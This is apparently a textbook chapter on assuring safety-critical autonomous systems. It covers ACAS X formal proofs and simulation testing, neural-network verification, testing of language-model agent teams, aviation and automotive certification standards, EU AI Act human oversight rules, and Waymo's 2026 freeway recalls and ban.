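In a compositional proof, engineers prove that each component satisfies its contract, then prove that the contracts together imply the property they want. This can greatly reduce the number of states to check. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so checking 400 joint states for each pair means checking only 18,000 states. But engineers also have to show that the whole group is safe whenever every pair is. The rule to give way to the right, for example, works for any two drones but can deadlock three.

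Brat, Bushnell and colleagues tried these methods on the autopilot in a NASA simulation of a twin-engine airliner (*Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System*, 2015). The simulation had no written requirements, so the team started with 88 requirements based on federal regulations and used Boeing 737 training manuals to turn them into 20 properties that a computer might check.

Their model checker proved the simpler properties in about two seconds each. It could not prove six others even with a limit of five hours, and two more tools also failed. One of the six was that the autopilot can climb at a commanded rate, which depends on three components. The researchers proved separately that the mode logic turns on the right controller, that the altitude controller sends no commands while it is off, and that the remaining controller pitches the aircraft in the right direction. The checker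 could then prove the full property using these facts as assumptions.

The work also revealed that some components sent commands while switched off and that the pilot's manual inputs did not override the autopilot on every axis. Both problems came from gaps in the simulation, which NASA had never meant to use as flight software.

The project took about 3.2 person-months, of which the automatic checking took only 0.2. Making the properties precise and writing down assumptions about the aircraft's physics took one person-month. For example, the requirement to climb at a defined rate "limited by" engine performance could mean that the engines might cap the climb rate, or that the autopilot only had to obey commands the engines could achieve. An aerospace expert had to help the team choose. Experts also had to confirm that the aircraft would climb when the autopilot commanded it to pitch up,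 because the proof assumed this.

### A safe region for ACAS X

ACAS X bases its advice on a large table of calculated scores, so engineers cannot review its decisions rule by rule. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked with the developers to compare that table with a separate mathematical proof.

The researchers wanted to rule out near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. No system can prevent all of these, because two aircraft may already be too close to avoid one. So for each advisory, the researchers worked out the positions and speeds from which following it is certain to keep the aircraft apart, which they called the safe region.

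Suppose ACAS X tells a pilot to climb. The safe region depends on the lowest path that still counts as following the advice. Let $v$ be the aircraft's current vertical speed relative to the other aircraft, $v^*$ the relative speed it must reach and $a$ the smallest acceleration the pilot may use. If the pilot reacts at once and $v$ is below $v^*$, the lowest permitted height after $t$ seconds is

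$$z(t)=\begin{cases}vt+\tfrac{1}{2}at^2 & \text{while the aircraft is still accelerating}\\[4pt] v^*t-\dfrac{(v^*-v)^2}{2a} & \text{after it reaches } v^*.\end{cases}$$

If the other aircraft starts at horizontal distance $r$ and relative height $h$, and the two are closing at speed $s$, the advisory is safe when, at every moment $t$,

$$|r-st|>500\quad\text{or}\quad h<z(t)-100.$$

Suppose, for example, that two aircraft are in level flight at the same height, approaching head-on at 800 feet a second. One gets an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second, and accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity. It needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. The aircraft close about 4,450 feet in that time and must still be 500 feet apart horizontally, so the advisory is safe only if they start at least about 4,950 feet apart. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before reacting,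 they need another 4,000 feet. The researchers made the harsher assumption that the pilot might accelerate up or down at a third of gravity during the delay.

They used a theorem prover called KeYmaera to prove that if every advisory meets this condition when ACAS X issues it, no near mid-air collision follows. The speeds and distances are symbols in the proof, so they could reuse the proof for later versions of the table. They also had to derive by hand a simpler form of the condition that a computer could test quickly. Kheterpal, Tang and Jeannin later automated that step in *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022).

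The proof assumes perfect sensors and a pilot who complies promptly and firmly enough. It also assumes that neither aircraft turns and that the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed. Drone A's software made much the same assumption about drone B.

### Comparing the proof with the real table

The researchers tested the advisories at 648.6 billion points in the table of a 2015 development version. With a three-second pilot delay, 2.3% of the points were counterexamples, where the table's advisory failed the test although another would have passed. The other 97.7% included points where no advisory would have passed, so not all of them were safe.

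*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), a longer study, reported those points separately. It examined about 196 billion points at which ACAS X had not already issued an advisory. About 15 billion were counterexamples, and at another 10 to 13 billion no available advisory passed. Together they made up 13% to 15% of the points, depending on the assumptions about the pilot. This is not a failure rate, because many points in the table describe situations that aircraft rarely meet.

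In one of the worrying counterexamples, an aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet a minute while another, 1,200 feet above it, descended at the same rate. If neither had changed course, the climbing aircraft would have passed about 1,000 feet above the other. Following the table's instruction to stop climbing would have brought the two within 67 feet of each other vertically about 22 seconds later. The main cause was a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which the developers began to correct. They had independently found a similar case through simulation.

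Most counterexamples were less serious. The original test treated each advisory as final, but ACAS X can issue new advice every second and often waits before disturbing the pilot. In their 2016 study, Jeannin and colleagues also accepted an advisory if a later one could still correct it. The number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, again depending on the assumed delay and acceleration.

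The ones that remained show where ACAS X could reach a point after which none of its advice would keep the aircraft clear of each other. In one case, an aircraft was descending at 2,000 feet a minute, and another aircraft 300 feet above it was descending at 3,000 feet a minute. Based on its table, ACAS X advised the lower aircraft to keep descending. The fastest descent it can advise, 2,500 feet a minute, was too slow to get clear, and a later order to climb would also have failed. An order to climb at the start would have worked.

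The comparison covered the points stored in the table but not the values that ACAS X calculates between them. It also left out the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight to avoid the ground and to coordinate with another aircraft. The researchers therefore did not prove that two equipped aircraft would choose opposite directions, which is a large omission for a system of several agents. They note that a 1997 proof for TCAS had assumed that the aircraft would do so.

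### When the other aircraft manoeuvres

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) dropped the assumption that the other aircraft holds its course. It treated the encounter as a game in which one pilot tries to avoid a collision and the other may do anything within set limits, including the worst possible action.

Suppose the other aircraft can accelerate vertically at up to $c$, and following the advisory requires a relative acceleration of at least $a$. The first pilot can guarantee this by accelerating at $a+c$ in the advised direction, whatever the other does. The aircraft must therefore be capable of

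$$a_{\max}\geq a+c.$$

If $a$ and $c$ are both a quarter of gravity, the pilot needs an acceleration of half of gravity. A pilot who does only the minimum that ACAS X expects has no such guarantee. The theorem shows that a successful manoeuvre exists, which is weaker than the earlier result that every manoeuvre complying with the advice succeeds.

The condition cannot hold between drones A and B if either may use its full acceleration, because they are identical and $c$ then equals $a_{\max}$. Neither drone can then be sure of escaping the other by manoeuvring harder. The fire service would have to limit how hard each may accelerate in normal flight, or make them coordinate.

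Cleaveland and colleagues proved results for an aircraft that manoeuvres vertically and, separately, for one that changes its horizontal closing speed. They extended only the vertical case to a sequence of advisories. Complexity was a serious obstacle. Their simplest proof took 18 seconds to check, the vertical proof with a sequence of advisories took about 23 minutes, and people had to simplify much of the arithmetic by hand.

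### Simulating encounters

Simulations can include the noisy sensors, slow pilots and coordination messages that these proofs leave out. They need realistic encounters, which come from a statistical model of how aircraft behave near one another, called an encounter model. Katz and colleagues explain that researchers built the models for ACAS X from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States.

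The researchers found encounters in the tracks and fitted two linked probability models to them. One generates the aircraft's starting positions and speeds, and the other their movements from moment to moment. The models preserve relationships in the data, such as the tendency of aircraft to fly faster at higher altitudes. When a controller is handling both aircraft, their movements are related, so the model generates them together. For aircraft flying by sight without a controller, it generates each path separately.

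Models also exist for small drones, hobbyists' drones, helicopter ambulances and balloons. Flight data are scarce for new kinds of aircraft, so developers have to rely partly on expert judgement. A model based on ambulance flights would poorly represent a helicopter that repeatedly descends over a fire.

Researchers run each encounter with and without the avoidance system and calculate a risk ratio:

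$$\text{risk ratio}=\frac{P(\text{near mid-air collision with the system})}{P(\text{near mid-air collision without it})}$$

MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2009) simulated 500,000 encounters based on American traffic. When both pilots followed their advisories, the risk ratio was 1.61% for TCAS II version 7.0 and 1.59% for version 7.1.

A low risk ratio can hide near collisions that the system itself causes. Suppose 1,000 simulated encounters would end in a near collision without the system. If the system fails to prevent 10 of them and causes 6 new ones, the risk ratio is 1.6%, the same as if it had failed to prevent 16 and caused none. Pilots and regulators may regard the two cases very differently. Researchers therefore count unresolved and induced near collisions separately.

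### Searching for rare failures

If a near collision happens once in a billion encounters, ordinary simulation needs billions of runs to measure the rate. Importance sampling needs far fewer because it simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur in real flight. Suppose the avoidance system fails only when the other aircraft suddenly levels off, which happens in one encounter in 10,000. Researchers can make it happen in half of their simulations, then count each resulting failure as 1/5,000 of a failure. The estimate is still correct on average, but the researchers must already have some idea which conditions are dangerous.

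Adaptive stress testing uses a learning program to search for the most likely ways a system can fail. Researchers have also used it to look for encounters that TCAS handles safely but ACAS X does not. This method is good at finding weaknesses, but it cannot show that none remain.

Older stress tests covered a wide range of difficult encounters. *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (Chludzinski, 2009) analysed about 8.4 million encounters, with manoeuvres timed to be as difficult as possible for TCAS. The table compares version 7.1 with version 7.0.

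| Situation | Near collisions that only 7.0 had | Near collisions that only 7.1 had |
|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft have TCAS, but one pilot ignores it | 648 | 40 |
| Only one aircraft has TCAS | 223 | 18 |
| Both aircraft have TCAS and both pilots follow it | 0 | 23 |

The new version was clearly better when one pilot did not cooperate, which was its purpose. But it introduced 23 failures when both pilots followed their instructions exactly. Most involved an aircraft climbing or descending at 5,000 feet a minute, and 21 involved an uncommon combination of equipment. The evaluators accepted this trade-off. The counts do not measure the risk in normal traffic, because the testers chose difficult encounters.

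An earlier draft of version 7.1 included another change, meant to fix unhelpful reversals that had appeared only in simulation. The change unexpectedly made results worse when both pilots followed their advisories, so the designers withdrew it. Testers therefore have to rerun the old encounters after every change.

Simulations can also make a system look safer than it is. Stroeve argues in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* that validation studies have paid only limited attention to sensor errors and to differences in how pilots respond. Pilot response matters because the benefit of TCAS falls sharply when one crew ignores it.

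### The evidence behind ACAS X

While designing ACAS X, the developers spent 15 months simulating versions of it, adjusting them by hand or with an automatic optimiser, and simulating them again. The proof team supplied counterexamples, which became further test encounters.

Flight tests then checked the simulations. During development, the team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major campaigns. These were far too few to measure how often a rare failure occurs, and the aircraft always had to stay a safe distance apart. But the flights revealed several performance problems and gave the team data to correct its simulation tools. The nine-month trial on ordinary flights revealed further problems with the traffic warnings and the tracking of other aircraft.

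Committees of regulators, manufacturers, pilots and controllers reviewed the safety and alerting figures as the design developed, and outside groups often ran their own evaluations. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report*, one of these evaluations, found that a version of the airliner system was 16% to 24% safer than TCAS II version 7.1 when pilots followed the advisories. The committees then published standards that include the program code, which gave regulators a basis for approval.

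Katz and colleagues present this as a model for certifying more complex decision-making systems. This is encouraging, but ACAS X was an unusually favourable case. Its developers had decades of radar data, a clear definition of failure, a small set of possible actions and an existing system for comparison, all of which the wildfire planning agent lacks.

### Three billion hours without a failure

Critical systems on airliners may fail only about once in a billion hours. Suppose testers want to support such a rate by running the system and waiting for failures. If failures happen at random at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below $\lambda$, testers need that chance to be at most 5%:

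$$e^{-\lambda T}\leq0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad T\geq\frac{\ln20}{\lambda}\approx\frac{3}{10^{-9}}=3\times10^{9}\text{ hours}.$$

All the world's passenger and cargo jets together fly about 75 million hours a year, so they would need 40 years to fly 3 billion hours. The three survey drones, each flying eight hours a day, would need more than 340,000 years. One failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and a significant change to the software would mean starting the test again.

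Running 3 billion simulated hours would support a claim of a low failure rate only in the simulator. If the encounter model doesn't include smoke, the simulated drones will never make the sidestep that destroyed A and B.

Engineers can reduce the testing by combining it with proof. Suppose they have proved that the drones cannot collide while their position data are accurate to within five metres. They then need to test only how often larger errors occur and how often those errors lead to a collision. About 30,000 hours without a larger error would support an error rate below one in 10,000 hours. If they deliberately cause 3,000 such errors and see no collision, that supports a collision rate below one in 1,000 errors. Multiplying the two rates gives less than one collision in 10 million hours. Direct testing would take 30 million hours to support the same rate. Each of the two results carries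 95% confidence, so the confidence that both hold is only about 90%. The deliberate errors must also resemble real ones.

### Proofs about neural networks

ACAS X also became one of the first test cases for neural-network verification. Its table takes up a lot of memory, so researchers trained small networks to imitate it. They then had to check whether the networks gave sensible advice for every input, not just the ones they had tried.

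Many neural networks consist of units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. For any given pattern of which units output zero, the network reduces to a linear formula that a solver can analyse exactly. A network with 300 units has up to $2^{300}$ such patterns, or about $10^{90}$, so verification tools try to rule out large groups of them at once. These tools can prove, for example, that a network always advises a climb when the other aircraft is below and both are flying level.

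That proves what the network advises, but engineers must still prove that the advice prevents a collision. Cleaveland and colleagues point out that these solvers do not handle continuous motion and need regions with straight boundaries, while the safe regions for a climbing aircraft have curved boundaries. Engineers can replace a curve with straight lines on its safe side, but this rejects some safe advice.

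A network that detects the helicopter in photographs is much harder to verify. ACAS X's inputs are a few numbers with clear meanings, such as height and speed, but an image has millions of numbers, and no formula separates the images that contain a helicopter from those that don't. Engineers therefore still depend mostly on measured error rates.

### When a language model writes the proof

In 2026, language models can write many machine-checked proofs about ordinary software. Engineers do not have to trust the model, because a separate program checks every step and rejects faulty proofs. Verification now takes much less work, so it is more practical for parts such as the drone's lease check or the harness code that rejects forbidden routes.

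Even when proofs take less effort, much of the verification work remains. In the NASA autopilot study, automatic checking and the arguments for splitting up properties took 0.45 of the 3.2 person-months. Most of the rest was spent preparing tools and models, deciding what the requirements meant and stating what the proof could assume. Language models can help with these tasks too, but a proof checker cannot detect that a precisely stated requirement is wrong.

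Suppose the fire service asks for a proof that no drone comes within 50 metres of any aircraft on the map. Even if the proof is correct, a survey drone may still hit the hobbyist's drone, which is not on the map. Drones that never take off would also satisfy the requirement, so the fire service needs a second requirement that the drones complete the survey when conditions allow.

A proof is also worthless if its assumptions contradict each other. For example, an engineer might mistakenly assume that the helicopter is always above 200 metres and always below 100. No flight can meet both assumptions, so any conclusion follows from them, including that the drones never collide. Engineers can catch this by using the tool to look for one example flight that meets all the assumptions. They can also put a deliberate fault in the software and see whether the proof fails, as it should. These checks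 are especially useful when the same language model has written the software, the requirement and the proof, because one misunderstanding could affect all three.

### Testing teams of language-model agents

Nobody has a complete formal description of how the planning agent behaves, so the fire service has to rely heavily on tests. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers on validating AI agents and found that ordinary software testing depends on assumptions that agents often break. The same test may produce different results on different days. Requirements such as "escalate appropriately" do not specify a correct output, and failures often come from interactions among a planner, its memory, its tools and other agents.

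Of the 262 papers, 105 mainly concerned agents' behaviour, and only 14 mainly concerned whether evidence stays valid as an agent's memory, software and surroundings change. This gap is important for the planning agent, which might pass every test in May and then keep a mistaken note about the valley in its memory until August. Research on groups of agents relied mostly on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks.

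These figures count papers but do not measure their quality, and a single reviewer decided which ones to include. Nearly 80% date from 2025 or 2026, so the balance could change quickly. Still, the review supports the conclusion that testers need to examine whole sequences of actions in realistic conditions as well as individual components.

Sun and colleagues' experiment, which divided the information in each puzzle between two language models, shows why a team needs its own tests. Testing each model alone on the full puzzle would not have revealed how much worse the models did in pairs. Puzzles are very different from aircraft, but the planning agent and the mapping agent also hold different information and have to ask each other for it.

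A team can also score well while behaving dangerously. In the aircraft simulation by Grosvenor and colleagues, further training made both successful missions and collisions more common. The fire service should therefore count close approaches, entries into closed airspace and late handoffs separately from completed surveys.

Testing the combined system also takes many runs. To show with 95% confidence that a team's rate of dangerous errors is below 1%, the team must complete $n$ independent missions without such an error, where $0.99^n\leq0.05$. This requires 299 missions. If they all repeat the same calm afternoon, the result supports the claim only for calm afternoons. The missions should therefore vary the smoke, the wind and the helicopter's path, and some should include lost messages, false map entries and an agent that stops halfway through a handoff.

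Verified code around the agents can make testing more manageable. If the harness blocks every route through airspace marked as closed, testers do not need to run millions of missions to show that the planning agent never proposes one. They can concentrate on errors that the harness would let through, such as a route based on a map that shows the helicopter in the wrong place.

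## Certification, law and control after approval

In most safety-critical industries, a regulator or another independent body must agree that the evidence is good enough, and certification is the formal version of that agreement. Even after 299 successful missions, the fire service could be a poor judge of its own system because it wants to start flying.

A certifier first asks what the system is for. The fire service might seek approval for three drones flying in daylight, in winds of up to 12 metres a second, with one trained operator and a helicopter that broadcasts its position. A night flight or a fourth drone would need a new decision. For driverless cars, engineers call the approved operating conditions the operational design domain.

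The applicant then does a hazard analysis and ranks the hazards by how much harm they could do. The higher a hazard ranks, the stronger the evidence has to be. A routine test may be enough for a fault that blurs photographs. A drone in the helicopter's path could kill the crew, so the certifier would want much stronger evidence for the monitor that prevents this, including a check by people who did not build it. This focuses effort on the most harmful hazards, but if the applicant ranks a hazard too low, all the later checks on it will be too weak.

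### Prescribed steps or an argument

Some rules prescribe a process in which developers must write requirements, trace each one to a test, have someone else review the tests, and keep the records. Other rules require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, the fire service might claim that no survey drone will come within 50 metres of the helicopter. It could support this with the proof of the monitor's braking rule, measurements of the delay in the helicopter's position reports, and results from test flights. A reviewer could then ask what happens when the helicopter's transponder is off.

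Critics of prescribed processes argue that developers can complete every step and still build something dangerous. The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and could push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below the worst category, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. American investigators found that Boeing had not tested how crews would cope with the other alerts that a failed sensor would set off.

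Defenders can reply that a safety case built on the same assumption about pilots would have been just as wrong. A common process also lets inspectors compare companies and notice when one has skipped work.

The people who write safety cases usually want approval, so they tend to look for evidence that the system is safe. After a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that its safety case had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Those involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because of its long record. Leveson has argued that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod review, wanted shorter cases that concentrate on the main risks, but did not recommend abandoning safety cases. Shorter cases still need reviewers with enough time and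 independence to challenge the argument.

### How aviation decides how much checking is enough

ARP4754B is an industry guideline for developing aircraft systems, and its companion ARP4761A describes how to assess their safety. Engineers start with the whole aircraft and work out what would happen if each function stopped or worked incorrectly. The severity of the worst effect sets an acceptable failure rate for the system and a level of rigour for its development. That level carries down to the software, where DO-178C lists the objectives that developers must meet. For large airliners, the scale is roughly as follows.

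| Worst effect | Acceptable rate per flight hour | Level | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10,000,000 | B | 69 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |

The levels determine how thoroughly developers must check the software and how many of the checks someone independent must perform, but they do not give the software a failure rate.

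Redundancy can lower the assurance level that a function must meet. If a catastrophe requires two independent functions to fail, engineers may develop one to level A and the other to level C, or both to level B. For a drone that combines a neural network with a simple monitor, they could develop the monitor to level A and the network to level C, though the network would still have to meet that level's 62 objectives.

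These assessments normally cover one aircraft. Drones A and B could each pass its assessment and still swerve into the other, unless the requirements covered their joint behaviour, as the standards for TCAS II and ACAS X do.

### Why learned components do not fit

DO-178C relies on developers being able to trace each requirement to particular lines of code, and each line back to a requirement. At level A, tests must also show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a drone must land if its battery is low or its radio fails. Three tests are enough: one with neither problem, one with only a low battery and one with only a failed radio.

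The same tests reveal very little about a neural network. Its code mostly repeats multiplications and additions, so a single photograph can exercise nearly every line, and a network that misses every helicopter it was meant to detect could still achieve full code coverage. The network's behavior depends on millions of numbers set during training, and nobody can trace one of them to a requirement such as "detect helicopters in smoke".

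Aviation companies still want such components because conventional methods struggle with some tasks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, give the examples of seeing in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path. In its gap analysis *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, SAE International, which publishes the ARP guidelines, explains why developers cannot rely on existing standards for this technology.

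SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, formed a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It would add requirements for the training data, the learning process and the conditions in which the component may operate. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish it in June 2026, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft until mid-September. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the next meeting for 7 December 2026 and ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December. The standard appears to be unfinished after seven years. Until it is ready, applicants must agree with the regulator on suitable evidence for each project.

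The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing its own rules in stages. In November 2025 it proposed general requirements for trustworthy AI, with comments due by February 2026, and planned a second proposal to apply them to specific areas of aviation. Its 2024 guidance covered machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and left more autonomous systems for later. A network that warns the operator about a helicopter would fit that guidance much better than a planning agent that sends routes by itself.

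### One car or the whole service

Road vehicles have separate standards for parts that fail and for parts that work as designed but handle road conditions poorly. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software. Engineers score each hazard from 1 to 3 for severity, 1 to 4 for how often the situation arises, and 1 to 3 for how hard it is for people to avoid the harm. A total of 10 requires the strictest level, D, while 9 requires C, 8 requires B and 7 requires A. Robotaxi hazards will often score 3 for difficulty of avoiding harm because there is no driver to take over.

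ISO 21448 covers accidents that happen without a malfunction, such as a car driving through a line of traffic cones because its software detects a gap. Engineers check for unsafe situations they know about and test widely to find others. UL 4600 is a standard for the whole safety case, with long lists of topics for developers to address but no single acceptable accident rate.

A United Nations working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving in January 2026 and sent it for a vote that June. The draft combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, a review of its safety case, tests on tracks and roads, and reports once vehicles are in use. The table compares how far each document covers a fleet together with its remote staff and servers.

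| Document | What it mainly assesses | Coverage of the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in a vehicle's electronics | Very little beyond the vehicle |
| ISO 21448 | A vehicle's limitations without a fault | Fleet data can reveal new hazards, but the vehicle remains the focus |
| UL 4600 | The complete safety case | Remote support, servers and maintenance count if safety depends on them |
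| Draft UN regulation | A type of vehicle and its manufacturer | Fleet reports count, but national rules govern much of the service |

Only an assessment of the whole service would consider many cars stopping at once, as happened in Wuhan.

California's April 2026 rules come closer to assessing a service. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that it would require a safety case covering hardware, software and operations. It also set qualifications for remote staff. If emergency officials close an area, a company has two minutes to direct its whole fleet to leave or avoid it.

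Companies must also report when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane, and whether several of their cars got stuck at the same time. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) justifies this by noting that the DMV had been learning about stuck cars from social media and news reports. It also cites the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more.

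The safety case must address 14 topics, according to a law firm's summary, Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Some companies objected that this went further than UL 4600's definition of a safety case. The California DMV kept the requirement but conceded in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that companies need not submit all of their evidence, which can be very long and technical. They must still describe how the evidence supports the case. The department can ask outside experts to help with its review, but a reviewer who sees only a description may miss a weak test that the full records would reveal.

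California also requires light vehicles to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. These miles can expose common mistakes but provide little evidence about rare ones. By the calculation used for aircraft, driving 50,000 miles without a certain kind of failure supports only the conclusion that it happens less than once in about 17,000 miles. American roads have about one death per 80 million miles driven.

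### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice abnormal behaviour, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much. The required measures depend on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

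The EU planned to apply these requirements from August 2026. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include safety components of road traffic management and of water, gas and electricity supply. For AI in products that already need a safety assessment under certain EU laws, the requirements apply from 2 August 2028.

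Article 14 applies only indirectly to cars and certified aircraft. Lawmakers must take its requirements into account when they write rules under the laws for those vehicles. The fire service's planning agent might fall under the Act in another way, because the list of high-risk uses includes systems that dispatch firefighters. It is debatable whether planning a drone survey counts as dispatching.

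Article 14 best fits a single system from one maker. Suppose the planning agent, the mapping agent and the drones come from three suppliers, and each product has a clear display and a stop button. Each product could satisfy Article 14 on its own, but the planning agent's stop button would not stop the drones. The operator needs one control that brings the whole group to a safe state, and perhaps no supplier has promised to provide it.

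The Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers covering the information and technical access the maker needs. An organisation that combines several products and puts the result into service under its own name may count as the maker. If the fire service counts as the maker, it becomes responsible for oversight of the combined system. But the supplier agreements do not cover the hobbyist or the helicopter company's software, which is not a component of the drones.

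### Agents in industrial plants

Industrial safety standards deal with this partly by keeping protection separate from control. Under IEC 61508 and its companion for process plants, IEC 61511, engineers decide how much each safety function must reduce the risk. A function at safety integrity level 3, about the highest that process plants normally use, may fail at most once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If two agents from different suppliers both raise the pressure in a tank, a separate device with its own sensor can still shut the supply valve without any information about why the pressure rose.

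In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published joint principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. They advised that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these systems. They also recommended sending data out of the plant's network for analysis, so that an AI system does not need permanent access to the controls.

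Further joint guidance in 2026, covering AI agents in general, advised organisations to start with low-risk tasks, avoid giving agents broad access, and prioritise the ability to contain and reverse mistakes over efficiency. A plant could follow this by letting an agent suggest a new temperature while ordinary software enforces the limits and a worker approves the change. The guidance is advisory and has no approval procedure behind it, and some physical damage, such as a burst tank, can't be prevented by trying to reverse the mistake afterwards.

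### Waymo's freeway restriction

Approval to drive on freeways did not guarantee that Waymo's cars would do so safely. The company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction.

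Waymo restricted freeway driving after both sets of incidents and decided in June to issue a recall. In the United States, a recall can consist of a software update, without a garage visit. Waymo's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covered 3,871 vehicles. It attributed the May incidents to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo changed the software to recognise these zones better and slow down in them, and enabled more remote assistance. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

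The problem came back. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the November recall papers list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

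On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from driverless rides and driverless testing on the state's freeways. It called the operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, despite the earlier corrections. The ban will remain until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*.

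The order applied only in California, but Waymo also paused freeway rides elsewhere while it reviewed its cars' performance. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the affected areas as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo then filed a second freeway recall on 19 November, this time for all 4,488 of its vehicles. It was still working on a permanent fix, so the interim remedy was to stay off freeways.

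Before April 2026, the DMV's rules allowed it only to suspend or revoke a permit. When cars from another company, Cruise, blocked emergency crews in 2023, the department had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. The new rules let it restrict a company by road type, area, weather, hours or number of cars. The department could therefore remove Waymo from freeways while the company kept providing more than half a million trips a week on other streets.

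The ban may have been justified even though nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents and Waymo reports that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A car driving at speed among construction workers is a hazard even if it hits no one. Average crash rates can also hide a high risk on a small share of miles. If one mile in 1,000 passes through a construction zone and the risk there is ten times higher, the overall risk rises by less than 1%.

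### One driver in thousands of cars

Approving Waymo's software amounts to licensing thousands of drivers who share every habit, whereas a driving examiner assesses one person, whose bad habits affect one car. The seven cars that made the same mistake in May were running the same software and had met the same kind of lane closure.

An error that is rare per mile can also become frequent across a large fleet. Suppose the software makes a particular dangerous error once every million miles. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would take about 83 years to drive that far. A fleet of 4,488 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would make the error about every two days.

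The same copying spreads improvements. Waymo updated every affected car within two weeks in June, faster than anyone could retrain thousands of human drivers. But an update may not fix the fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a recall that Waymo issued in December 2025 because its cars could stop for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), NHTSA is now investigating whether the update failed, and most of the violations happened after Waymo had deployed it.

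A company can limit the damage from a bad update by trying it on a few cars first. If an update introduces an error that occurs once in 100,000 miles, fifty cars driving 100 miles a day would need 60 days to have a 95% chance of making it at least once. The whole fleet would drive the same distance in 16 hours, but would make the error about three times on average. A slow release is safer if the new software has an undiscovered fault, but it leaves most cars with the old fault for two months. A company can avoid that choice by restricting the fleet until the trial ends, as Waymo did when it stopped driving on freeways, but it provides less service in the meantime.

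Regulators differ on which changes need their approval. In aviation, developers identify the parts a change could affect and verify them again, and the regulator must approve major changes. UN Regulation 156, which applies in Europe and Japan but not in the United States, requires carmakers to have an audited system for managing updates. Carmakers must return to the approval authority if an update affects something the authority approved. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", such as an unplanned change that affects whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements.

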